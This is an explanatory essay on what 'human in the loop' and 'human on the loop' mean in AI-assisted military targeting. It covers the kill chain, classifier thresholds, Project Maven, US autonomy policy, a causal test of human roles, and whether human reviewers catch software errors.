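# Man in the Loop or Man on the Loop: The Human Operator's Role in Military AI Decision Support

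## How an AI recommendation becomes a strike

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force decides what to attack, by what means and on whose authority. Computers have helped with parts of it for decades. Over roughly the past ten years, artificial intelligence (AI) software has begun to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them and propose a weapon for each. Governments, officers and scholars disagree about where in that process a human must still exercise judgment. Writers on this debate long used the phrases "man in the loop" and "man on the loop", and now use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

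Targeting covers much more than the moment a bomb hits a building, which is what laypeople usually picture. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a British defence institute, points out that it begins before anyone uses force. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she estimated that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work. Most of what leads to a strike therefore happens at desks, before a pilot or gunner hears of it, and militaries first used AI for this desk work.

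### From detection to attack

Military staffs plan for some targets in advance, while others turn up unexpectedly. Staffs usually work on planned targets 24 to 96 hours ahead, according to *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff. American forces run this "deliberate" targeting as a cycle. The commander sets objectives. Staff then develop possible targets, have the intelligence community check the evidence, confirm that an attack would be lawful, and rank the remaining targets in a list for the commander to approve. Analysts match weapons to targets, the commander assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and the staff assess the results.

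A target that appears too late for the list goes through "dynamic" targeting, which has the same substance in much less time, sometimes minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. (The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports doctrine updates released in May 2026 that touch on dynamic targeting, so details of staff procedure may differ between editions.)

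In a hypothetical case, an army is losing supplies to truck-mounted rocket launchers. A radar satellite passes over a farming valley, and software marks one vehicle, parked beside a barn at the edge of a village, as a probable launcher. That mark is a nomination, meaning a proposed target that nobody has yet approved.

*Find.* Before the satellite passed, the commander had made launchers a high priority, and intelligence staff had written a collection plan that pointed sensors at this valley. Air Force doctrine tells commanders not to task sensors without some idea of what they may collect.

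*Fix.* Staff in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, now have to establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it is. They divert a drone, whose camera shows a row of long tubes under a tarpaulin that could be rocket tubes or irrigation pipe. An analyst uses recorded radar data to trace the truck back to a field from which rockets were launched an hour earlier. Doctrine encourages such backward tracing, though usually to find the base a vehicle came from. The analyst also estimates how long the truck will stay there, because that determines how much time is available for everything else.

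*Track.* The drone keeps the truck in view. If it loses the truck under trees, the staff go back to fixing its position, and perhaps to finding it.

The *target* step can be the longest because most of the checking happens here. Staff check the location against the positions of their own troops and the no-strike list, which includes places such as hospitals and churches. They also check the rules of engagement, which are orders that limit when and how a force may fight. These orders can be stricter than the law but never looser. Two legal principles matter most. Distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

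If the truck is a launcher, it is a military objective, but the farmhouse forty metres away is not. One specialist estimates what different weapons would do to the house and anyone inside it, and another works out which weapon would still destroy the truck, a task called weaponeering. A large bomb would bring down the farmhouse wall, but a small guided missile probably would not. It might also be possible to wait until the truck drives away from the house. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the United States, advises on all of this but does not decide. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, commanders and operators make the targeting decision.

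Which commander approves a strike depends on how the authority to engage has been delegated. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, may pass it to the air commander, who may pass it to the officer running current operations. That officer can give it to an aircrew, along with criteria that the crew must confirm are met before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander holds the authority. In the invented case, the current-operations officer holds the authority, looks at the file and approves the strike.

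In the engage step, the staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the drone's crew. The crew must receive and understand the order before they fire.

*Assess.* After the strike, the military uses sensors to check whether the target was a launcher, whether it was destroyed, and whether the farmhouse is still standing. The answers determine whether it strikes again. In principle, they could also be used to measure how often nominations of this kind are right.

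According to the same doctrine, a force with less planning time may attack with a poorly suited munition or give less thought to fuse settings and direction of approach, which raises the risk of harming civilians and hitting friendly troops. Commanders are expected to weigh these risks against the risk of letting the target go.

### How the software came to mark the truck

The program that marked the truck is a classifier, which sorts what is in an image into categories. It learns from examples rather than from written rules for what a launcher looks like. Developers gather many images, and human annotators label what they show, such as a launcher, lorry or harvester. In training, the developers run these images through a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, and change the numbers until the network's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. According to the Wikipedia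 article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand by December 2017 for the first training sets of the Pentagon's best-known programme of this kind.

The network produces a raw number for each category when it is given a new image. The last step, the softmax function, turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the raw numbers for the truck are 3.0 for launcher, 1.0 for lorry and 0.5 for harvester, the launcher score is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰·⁵), or 20.1 / 24.5, which is about 0.82. The lorry score is 0.11 and the harvester score is 0.07.

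Lowrance and colleagues describe the scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.82 would mean an 82 percent chance that the truck is a launcher. They add that the quality of the prediction depends on how closely the new image resembles the training images. A network trained on exposed vehicles in summer will probably make mistakes about half-hidden ones in winter. The scores must also add up to 1 across the categories the developers chose. If the developers included no category for a truck carrying irrigation pipe, the scores for such a truck will still add up to 1, divided among launcher, lorry and harvester.

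A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the system treats something as a target. At any threshold, the system can mark a harmless person or object as a target (a false positive) or fail to mark a real target (a missed threat). Suppose the valley holds 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier marks nine launchers and 30 other vehicles, so nine of its 39 nominations are right. With a threshold of 0.95, it might mark six launchers and four other vehicles. More than half of those nominations are right, but four launchers go on firing. These numbers are invented, but raising the threshold generally reduces false positives at the risk of missing more threats. At the 0.8 threshold, fewer than one in four of the marked vehicles are launchers, even though every one scored at least 0.8. This can happen whenever a valley full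 of farm machinery looks unlike the training set.

An analyst who reviews nominations may spot false positives but will never see a missed threat, because the software has put nothing on the screen to review. Lowrance and colleagues note that the only remedy is for people to spot-check raw imagery without cues from the software. A commander also learns little from a single accuracy figure, because it combines both kinds of error. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that an early classifier recognized people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. That figure does not show how the remaining 20 percent divided between false positives and missed threats.

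### The Maven Smart System

That classifier came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because its drones and satellites were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industrial partner. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform that puts results from Maven's classifiers and many other sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a targeting scenario. A possible target appears on screen in a yellow box. The user checks the label, selects the target, and gets a ranked comparison of nearby aircraft or other weapons, with time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the effects in the same program.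 The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

In the case of the truck, the yellow box would stand for the find step, the analyst's check for part of the fix step, and the ranked list for weaponeering. The version that an American army corps used in exercises also carries the request for approval up the chain of command. Palantir has since added large language models, which let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English. These functions have run on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and in mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is contesting in court, and President Trump gave federal agencies six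 months to stop using Claude. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for the platform, and in March the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent budgeted programme.

Much of the system's reputation rests on one comparison. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the study, the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American history. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) dates the corps's achievement to 2022 and credits the analysis to Georgetown and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS cites the same comparison by quoting Probasco,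 so it is not a second measurement.

The comparison is between a cell of 2,000 people at war in 2003 and a cell of 20 in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They studied how the army managed to develop the software and deliberately left operational details unpublished. The comparison is of headcount at a similar level of performance, and it is decent evidence that the software saves a great deal of staff work in assembling data and passing requests along. It includes no error rate for either cell, so it doesn't show whether 20 people catch as many false positives as 2,000 did.

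Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Support, autonomy and the border between them

Probasco calls the Maven Smart System a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people who decide. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang observe in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that international debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, though decision-support systems may matter more. The hardware does not always determine which category a system belongs to. The air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, in American service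 since the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when their operators switch that mode on.

The test is whether a person acts between the selection of the target and the attack, but it does not specify what that person has to know or do. In the truck example above, an analyst noticed that the tubes might be pipe and looked for more evidence, and an officer read the file. In a second version, the software scores the truck at 0.97, picks the drone, estimates the damage to the farmhouse and shows the officer a box, a number and a button. The officer presses the button after four seconds, as with the previous sixty targets. Both versions involve a decision-support system, and both satisfy the assurance that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, gave in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Yet in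 the second version the software has in effect selected the target, and if the officer never refuses, removing the officer would not change which trucks get hit.

Real proposals fall between these two versions. Lowrance and colleagues worry that a wide satellite sweep could produce thousands of detections within seconds, far more than the available analysts can re-inspect. They propose an automatic controller that weighs the classifier's confidence, the likelihood of hitting civilians or friendly troops, and the risk the commander will accept at the time. Detections that pass would skip re-inspection and move to the next step, while the rest would wait for a human. They reserve the last stage, validation and authorisation, for people, and they regard the shortcut as safer because that stage exists. The authorising officer would therefore be the first person to look at some targets.

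Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role. They think that in some situations people will remain the official decision-makers without enough involvement or critical thought. Ekelhof thinks the debate should shift from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, because targets are selected in several phases, many of them far from any weapon.

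### Three places for a human role

*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a framework for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, places critical human decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shows how they influence one another. The proposals for controlling AI in targeting concentrate on three points in the process the truck went through.

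The earliest point comes before deployment, and so before the find step, when developers and commanders choose the training images, labels, threshold, tests and limits on where the system may operate. Their choices determine whether the classifier has a category for trucks that carry pipe, perhaps a year before the satellite passes over the valley.

Authorisation comes at the end of the target step, when the officer has the file and the truck is still by the barn. With a human in the loop, no strike happens unless that person authorises it at this point.

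The last point comes during execution, in the engage step. With a human on the loop, the system would select the truck and fire by itself while a person watched and could stop it. If a child walked out of the barn after the missile was launched, that person would have the seconds left before impact to notice and steer the missile away, if the weapon allowed that.

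## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Control engineering supplies the usual names for the officer who approves the strike on the truck and for the person who could steer the missile away from the child. Engineers call a process a loop when its effects return to the point where it began. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches on the heater if the room is too cold, and the warmer air then changes the next measurement. If someone reads a thermometer and switches on the heater by hand, the loop runs through that person, who is therefore "in the loop".

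### From control engineering to weapons

Engineers were using the phrase "in the loop" by 1965. DiNapoli recounts in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA that year and divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase but grants that the division worked well for many years.

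The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors distinguished direct teleoperation, in which a person steers a remote machine, from supervisory control, in which a computer steers while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) connects the later phrase "human on the loop" with growing automation in military, aviation and vehicle systems. According to the paper, the phrase usually means that a person can intervene but does not have to.

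Military planners adopted both phrases. The US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Many people in the armed forces now take "the loop" to mean the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), fighter pilot John Boyd's account of how a combatant acts, although the engineering phrase predates it.

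Writers on weapons still cite the threefold definition in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force on its own, under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction. The report also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop, even with an operator at the console, but people often leave out this qualification when they repeat the definition.

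### The American categories

Two days after that report, the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. It sorted weapons by who selects the target and did not use loop terms for its categories. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched those categories to the loop terms, and the match still roughly holds for the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced the original directive.

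| Loop term | Nearest US category | Who selects the target | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | An operator | No strike |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | The strike goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | The strike goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it |

In American usage, "autonomous" covers the last two rows, so an official who calls a weapon autonomous may mean one that a person is watching. The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the same edition defines an operator as a person.

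The match in the top row is looser than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator chose what it attacks. The operator may choose an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which doesn't specify how much the operator must know about the target. An officer who presses a button for a vehicle that software has picked out might count as having selected it.

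American policy contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often reassure audiences that it does. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so these categories may change.

### A causal test

"In" and "on" are spatial words, and it is unclear what being "on" a decision means. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a question about cause and effect. The paper covers AI in general, against the background of European civilian law, but Baum and Laux intend their definitions to sharpen the older ones from the weapons debate.

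A person is in the loop of a process that ends in a decision, such as the decision to fire at one truck, if and only if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run produces a decision without them, and in at least one possible run they step in and prevent, change or override that decision or the process itself. Under both definitions, the person must have the role because of these facts about cause and effect.

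Baum and Laux call the contribution of a person in the loop constitutive, because it is part of the decision, and compare it to a gate. They call the contribution of a person on the loop corrective, and compare it to a switch that can redirect a process already running. If the officer falls asleep, the truck survives when the officer is in the loop, but the missile hits it when the officer is on the loop. When the officer is out of the loop, the missile hits the truck whether the officer is asleep or awake.

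The distinction is harder to apply to someone who watches closely and deliberately does nothing. Suppose an operator sees the system select the truck, checks the video, agrees that the tubes are rocket tubes and keeps her hands off the controls. If the system needs her endorsement before it can fire, giving it is a contribution, however routine, and she is in the loop. If it does not, this strike would have gone ahead in the same way without her, and she is on the loop.

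Her watching still matters, because she would have stopped the attack had the tubes been irrigation pipe. Baum and Laux think that effective oversight consists largely of this readiness. In their view, she also certifies the decision by staying silent. If she steps in, she becomes a necessary cause of that one outcome, but her role in the process is still corrective, because the next strike will again go ahead without her. An investigator therefore cannot tell someone's role from a single strike, and would need to know what the system does when that person is absent.

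### Authorising, supervising and training

In the weapons debate, a person in the loop authorises an attack and a person on the loop supervises one. Machine-learning engineers instead use "human in the loop" to mean people who label or correct the data a program learns from. In active learning, for example, the program repeatedly selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. The phrase has spread well beyond labelling, and *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies it to data curation, training, checking decisions and governance after deployment.

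A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that it built the launcher classifier with a human in the loop, and then put the classifier in a weapon that fires without human approval. The people who labelled the images affect which vehicles the software marks, but they cannot refuse a strike and don't know when one is about to happen.

Cheng and Cheng also adopt a distinction from Natarajan and colleagues that nearly reverses the military sense. Natarajan's group uses "AI in the loop" when people decide and software assists them, and "human in the loop" when the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. In these terms, an officer who reads the whole file on the truck before deciding would be using AI in the loop, and "human in the loop" would mean something closer to supervision.

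Some military and legal writers use "in the loop" to cover development as well. DiNapoli quotes the jurist James Baker, who argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. He also quotes Air Force officials who praised an exercise for putting "warfighters in the loop early", during software development. Baker's usage excludes no weapon, since humans program even the weapons that nobody can stop.

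Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" similarly, but more carefully. In what they call the anticipatory mode, a person sets constraints or limits of authority before the system acts and isn't watching when it does. To distinguish this from ordinary design, they require that the person be shaping a process already in service, have a specific deployment in mind, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. A commander who reviews last week's nominations and raises the classifier's threshold for next week would meet these conditions, but an annotator who labelled images once, a year earlier, would not.

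Calling someone "on the loop" because they helped train an algorithm departs from the standard definition. Human Rights Watch reserved the phrase for an operator who can override the weapon, and helping to train the algorithm last year does not let anyone override a strike today. Resetting the threshold every week does not let a commander stop a missile already in flight either. Baum and Laux accept that a person on the loop can determine the outcome of a particular decision only through live supervision. "Judgment before deployment" is a clearer name for what developers and annotators contribute because it does not imply that anyone is watching.

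Specialists also confuse authorising with supervising. Jesse Crifasi, a retired artillery targeting officer, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute about integrating AI into army targeting. He says one lesson of existing research is that commanders must remain "the final arbiters of lethal force", and he calls this the principle of "human-on-the-loop decision-making". Yet a system with a human on the loop can act without waiting for a decision, so a commander who must rule before the system acts is in the loop. Crifasi probably means in the loop, because he also wants doctrine to specify decision points that require human intervention. But a procurement officer who took his phrase literally could order a system that fires unless someone objects.

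Companies add to the confusion. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the defence firm Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. If he was right, the military uses the drone with a human in the loop, regardless of what the drone could do by itself.

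### Four hard cases

Suppose the system selects the truck and shows an officer a 30-second countdown, after which it will fire unless she vetoes the strike. She is on the loop because the missile will launch even if she does nothing. She would be in the loop if the nomination lapsed unless she approved it within 30 seconds, although the screen, the evidence and the time pressure could all be identical. A well-known scale of automation (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) puts approval at level 5 and a timed veto at level 6, as if the machine merely had a little more authority. Baum and Laux argue that the human role changes in kind between those two levels. Adding a "confirm" button beside the countdown would still leave her on the loop, since they treat confirming a process that would have finished anyway as corrective.

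The officer is on the loop only if she can actually use the 30 seconds. Baum and Laux do not count the driver of a self-driving car as a live supervisor of its emergency braking, which may happen too fast for anyone to correct. The same doubt applies to C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes two accounts of its operator's role. In a US Army publication, the operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. According to the writer Peter Singer, the operator has a veto and half a second to use it, which would put the operator on the loop at best.

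In the next case, an officer approves a list of 50 targets with one signature, and the system attacks them over the following six hours. It would attack none of them without her signature, so she is necessary to every strike and the causal test puts her in the loop. Under the American category, she is also in the loop if the list names 50 individual vehicles, but not if it reads "up to 50 launchers in this valley", because that is a general class and an operator has not selected any of its members.

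The difficulty is that the situation can change during the six hours. By the time the system reaches number 37, that truck may be standing next to a school. If nobody has to look again, the officer was in the loop for putting the truck on the list, but no one is in the loop for deciding whether to strike it now. Someone who watches and can cross targets off would be on the loop for that decision. Commanders approved target lists long before AI, but crews then had to carry out each attack and could notice that something had changed. The causal test also doesn't measure how much thought the officer gave the list before signing it. An officer who spent ten minutes on it would have given each target an average of 12 seconds.

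A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. An operator releases one over the valley to attack any rocket launcher it detects. The strike could not happen without her release, so she is in the loop on a generous description of the process. But she has not chosen the truck, and she may not know it exists when she releases the munition. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

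The operator's role depends on the decision. She is in the loop for the launch but out of the loop for the choice of this vehicle, unless a video link lets her call off the dive, in which case she is on the loop. The dispute about autonomous weapons concerns selecting and attacking targets, so the choice of vehicle should decide the label. Likewise, the officer's signature on the list counts for more than the release of the munition, because it meant that a person had settled which 50 objects the system would attack.

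Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a specific formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The operator selected the formation, but if the swarm has to work out which tanks in the area belonged to it, the swarm is selecting the targets.

The last case is the analyst who sees only what the software has not filtered out. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier passed on 39 of the 1,000 vehicles in the valley. If no strike can go ahead without the analyst's approval, she is in the loop for each of those 39. She is out of the loop for the other 961, which the software filtered out without her, unless she can open the raw imagery or have the threshold lowered.

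Filtering can also undermine the approvals she does give. Suppose the software shows her the tubes under the tarpaulin but leaves out footage from that morning of farmworkers loading pipe. Her approval is still necessary to the process, so the causal test gives the same result as if she had seen everything. Baum and Laux also ask whether a person forms a judgment independently of the system or through it. They call an arrangement hybrid when the person could not have reached the same judgment without the system's representation of the situation, and they warn that this dependence erodes a person's capacity to assess the system. An analyst with the raw footage on a second monitor is a much better check on the system than one without it, even though their causal role is the same.

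### Which loop, and is there one?

The list and the munition both show that the answer can depend on where the process is taken to begin and end, and critics object to the whole vocabulary for this reason. An essay in the magazine Providence makes this objection using the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the release, but not if it includes only the interception.

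DiNapoli makes the same point about adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop of driving the car but on the loop of keeping a distance from the car in front. He thinks the problem gets worse with more capable machines, such as the unmanned "loyal wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with human pilots. The pilot is supposed to call plays, as in American football, for the aircraft to carry out. It is unclear which loop matters if the aircraft leaves its task to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot.

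The best reply is that the label does depend on the loop but still has meaning once the loop is specified, just as "taller" has meaning once someone names the people being compared. Baum and Laux accept that a person's role depends on how the process is defined, and they expect one person to have several roles at once. Their example is a car that asks the driver before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself. For weapons, the decision that matters is fairly clear, because the main definitions all concern selecting and attacking a target. The AMRAAM pilot picked the aircraft to be shot down, and so was in the loop.

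The problem with this reply is that a loyal wingman might make dozens of decisions in one flight, and a single label for the whole aircraft would hide most of them. An official who is free to define the loop can always make it broad enough to include somebody, as Baker does. So the claim that a weapon has a human in the loop is informative only when it specifies which decision the human is in the loop for.

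Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that decision systems contain no loop at all. In Sheridan's diagrams, information flowed from sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the machine, forming a real loop. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means receiving information. A system that recommends a decision draws data from many sources, and its output does not routinely go back to them. They do find a loop in interactive machine learning, where people's corrections improve the program, but that loop is not designed for oversight. They call the misuse of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it lets companies and commentators present a system in the best possible light.

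This seems right about the metaphor, but it does little to weaken the distinction. Baum and Laux's definitions would work just as well without the word "loop", because they depend only on what happens with and without the person's contribution. Targeting is also closer to Sheridan's machines than a credit-scoring program is. An operator who watches a missile's camera and can steer the missile is part of a control loop in the old engineering sense, and a staff that assesses a strike before deciding whether to strike again is part of a slower one.

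The charge of humanwashing is harder to answer. The officer who approves a strike after four seconds, just as he approved the previous sixty, is a necessary part of the process, so a government could truthfully say it keeps a human in the loop. DiNapoli complains that the phrase sets no minimum standard for the human's contribution. Baum and Laux agree that someone can meet their definition of being in the loop without providing oversight. An overseer, in their sense, must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who hears the phrase to ask whether the human acts during training or operation, what effect the human is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. For the officer, that evidence would have to include how often he refuses a strike and whether the strikes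 he refuses are the mistaken ones.

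## Approving each strike, and whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Supporters of a rule requiring a human in the loop argue that a reviewer who looks at every nomination will catch some of the software's mistakes. They also argue that approval makes a specific person responsible for each decision to kill, and that the rule limits killing to the pace at which people can read and think.

The first and third claims are about what happens when people review nominations, so experiments and arithmetic can test them. The second is about responsibility and morality, so reviewers' record of catching errors can't prove or disprove it.

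### What a reviewer needs

Approving a strike is a real decision only if the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time, competence and the freedom to refuse without penalty.

Independent evidence is evidence other than the classifier's score and the image that produced it. If the classifier misread the tubes under the tarpaulin in the satellite image, an officer looking at the same image may well misread them too. Drone video from another angle, or the radar trace back to the launch site, can reveal the error. Independence also matters when adding reviewers. Suppose two people each catch 30 percent of wrong nominations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 49 of every 100 wrong nominations (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If they look at the same cropped image and make the same mistakes, the number stays close to the 70 that one reviewer would miss.

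The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. A tank alone in a desert takes less checking than a truck forty metres from a farmhouse. A reasonable test is whether a reviewer with a doubt could investigate it before the deadline. The analyst who wondered about irrigation pipe, for example, had to wait for a drone to arrive.

A competent reviewer has to know the target and the software well enough to recognize a launcher and to tell which conditions make the classifier's scores unreliable.

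An officer can easily lose the freedom to refuse a strike even if no one forbids refusals. The officer may have to justify refusals in writing but not approvals, or may serve under a commander who counts approved targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that an organisation could instruct personnel through its standing procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation's leaders, since the operator would only be following instructions.

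To catch the machine's errors, a reviewer needs expertise, time, freedom to refuse, and evidence other than the machine's output. An expert who has ten minutes and isn't afraid to refuse, but can see only the machine's yellow box, can only confirm that the box looks plausible.

### What a review would achieve

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 30 percent of the wrong nominations and 5 percent of the right ones, they stop 30 wrong strikes and 45 right ones, and they approve 70 wrong strikes and 855 right ones.

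Review lowers the share of strikes that are wrong from 10 percent to 7.6 percent (70 out of 925). It spares 30 groups of people or harmless objects from attack, but human reviewers still approve strikes on seven in ten of the wrong nominations.

The general formula is short. Let p be the share of nominations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and f the share of right ones that they refuse. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is then

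p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If c and f are equal, this comes to p, what it was before the review. Reviewers who refused three in ten nominations at random would also stop 30 wrong strikes, but 10 percent of the remaining strikes would still be wrong. So a high refusal rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. They catch errors only to the extent that they refuse wrong nominations more often than right ones.

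The reviewers in the example also let 45 real targets go to stop 30 wrong strikes, or 1.5 real targets for each wrong strike stopped. This seems a good trade if each wrong strike would have killed a family and each missed launcher fires one more salvo at a supply depot. It is less clearly good if the salvos land on a town.

As the software improves, reviewers stop more right strikes for each wrong one. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewers behave as before. They now stop three wrong strikes and about 50 right ones. They may also become less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the reviewers'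 catch rate fell to 10 percent, they would stop one wrong strike and approve nine. A commander should still prefer the better software, because nine wrong strikes are far fewer than the earlier 70, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the software.

Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 167 hours at ten minutes each. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) recounts intelligence sources' allegation that Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds on each nomination from the Lavender system, though others dispute this. Commanders will want to know whether the slower review catches enough extra errors to justify thirty times the labour, and whether a catch rate of 30 percent is even roughly accurate.

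### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Experiments with members of the Israeli armed forces suggest that people approving strikes do not automatically accept the machine's recommendations, although much of the legal and ethical writing on the subject assumes they will. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the study, *Black Box Warfare*, online in July 2026. The lawyer Yahli Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments on the replica with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

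The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a simulated decision in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target. If soldiers deferred to computers because computers seem objective, we would expect them to have approved more strikes when the intelligence came from AI.

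Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when they expected high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and they found no evidence of automation bias. The difference disappeared when they gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

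The experiment is good evidence against the idea that soldiers obey a recommendation simply because a machine produced it, since the replica was realistic and the participants belonged to a force that has used such systems in war. It is much weaker evidence that soldiers would catch a machine's errors. Suppose they approved 80 percent of the strikes recommended by a human officer and 70 percent of those recommended by the software. They would be warier of the software, but if half of the recommendations from each source were wrong, they would still approve many wrong strikes from both. Their preference would also be sensible if human officers were more reliable. Algorithm aversion in the strict sense means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

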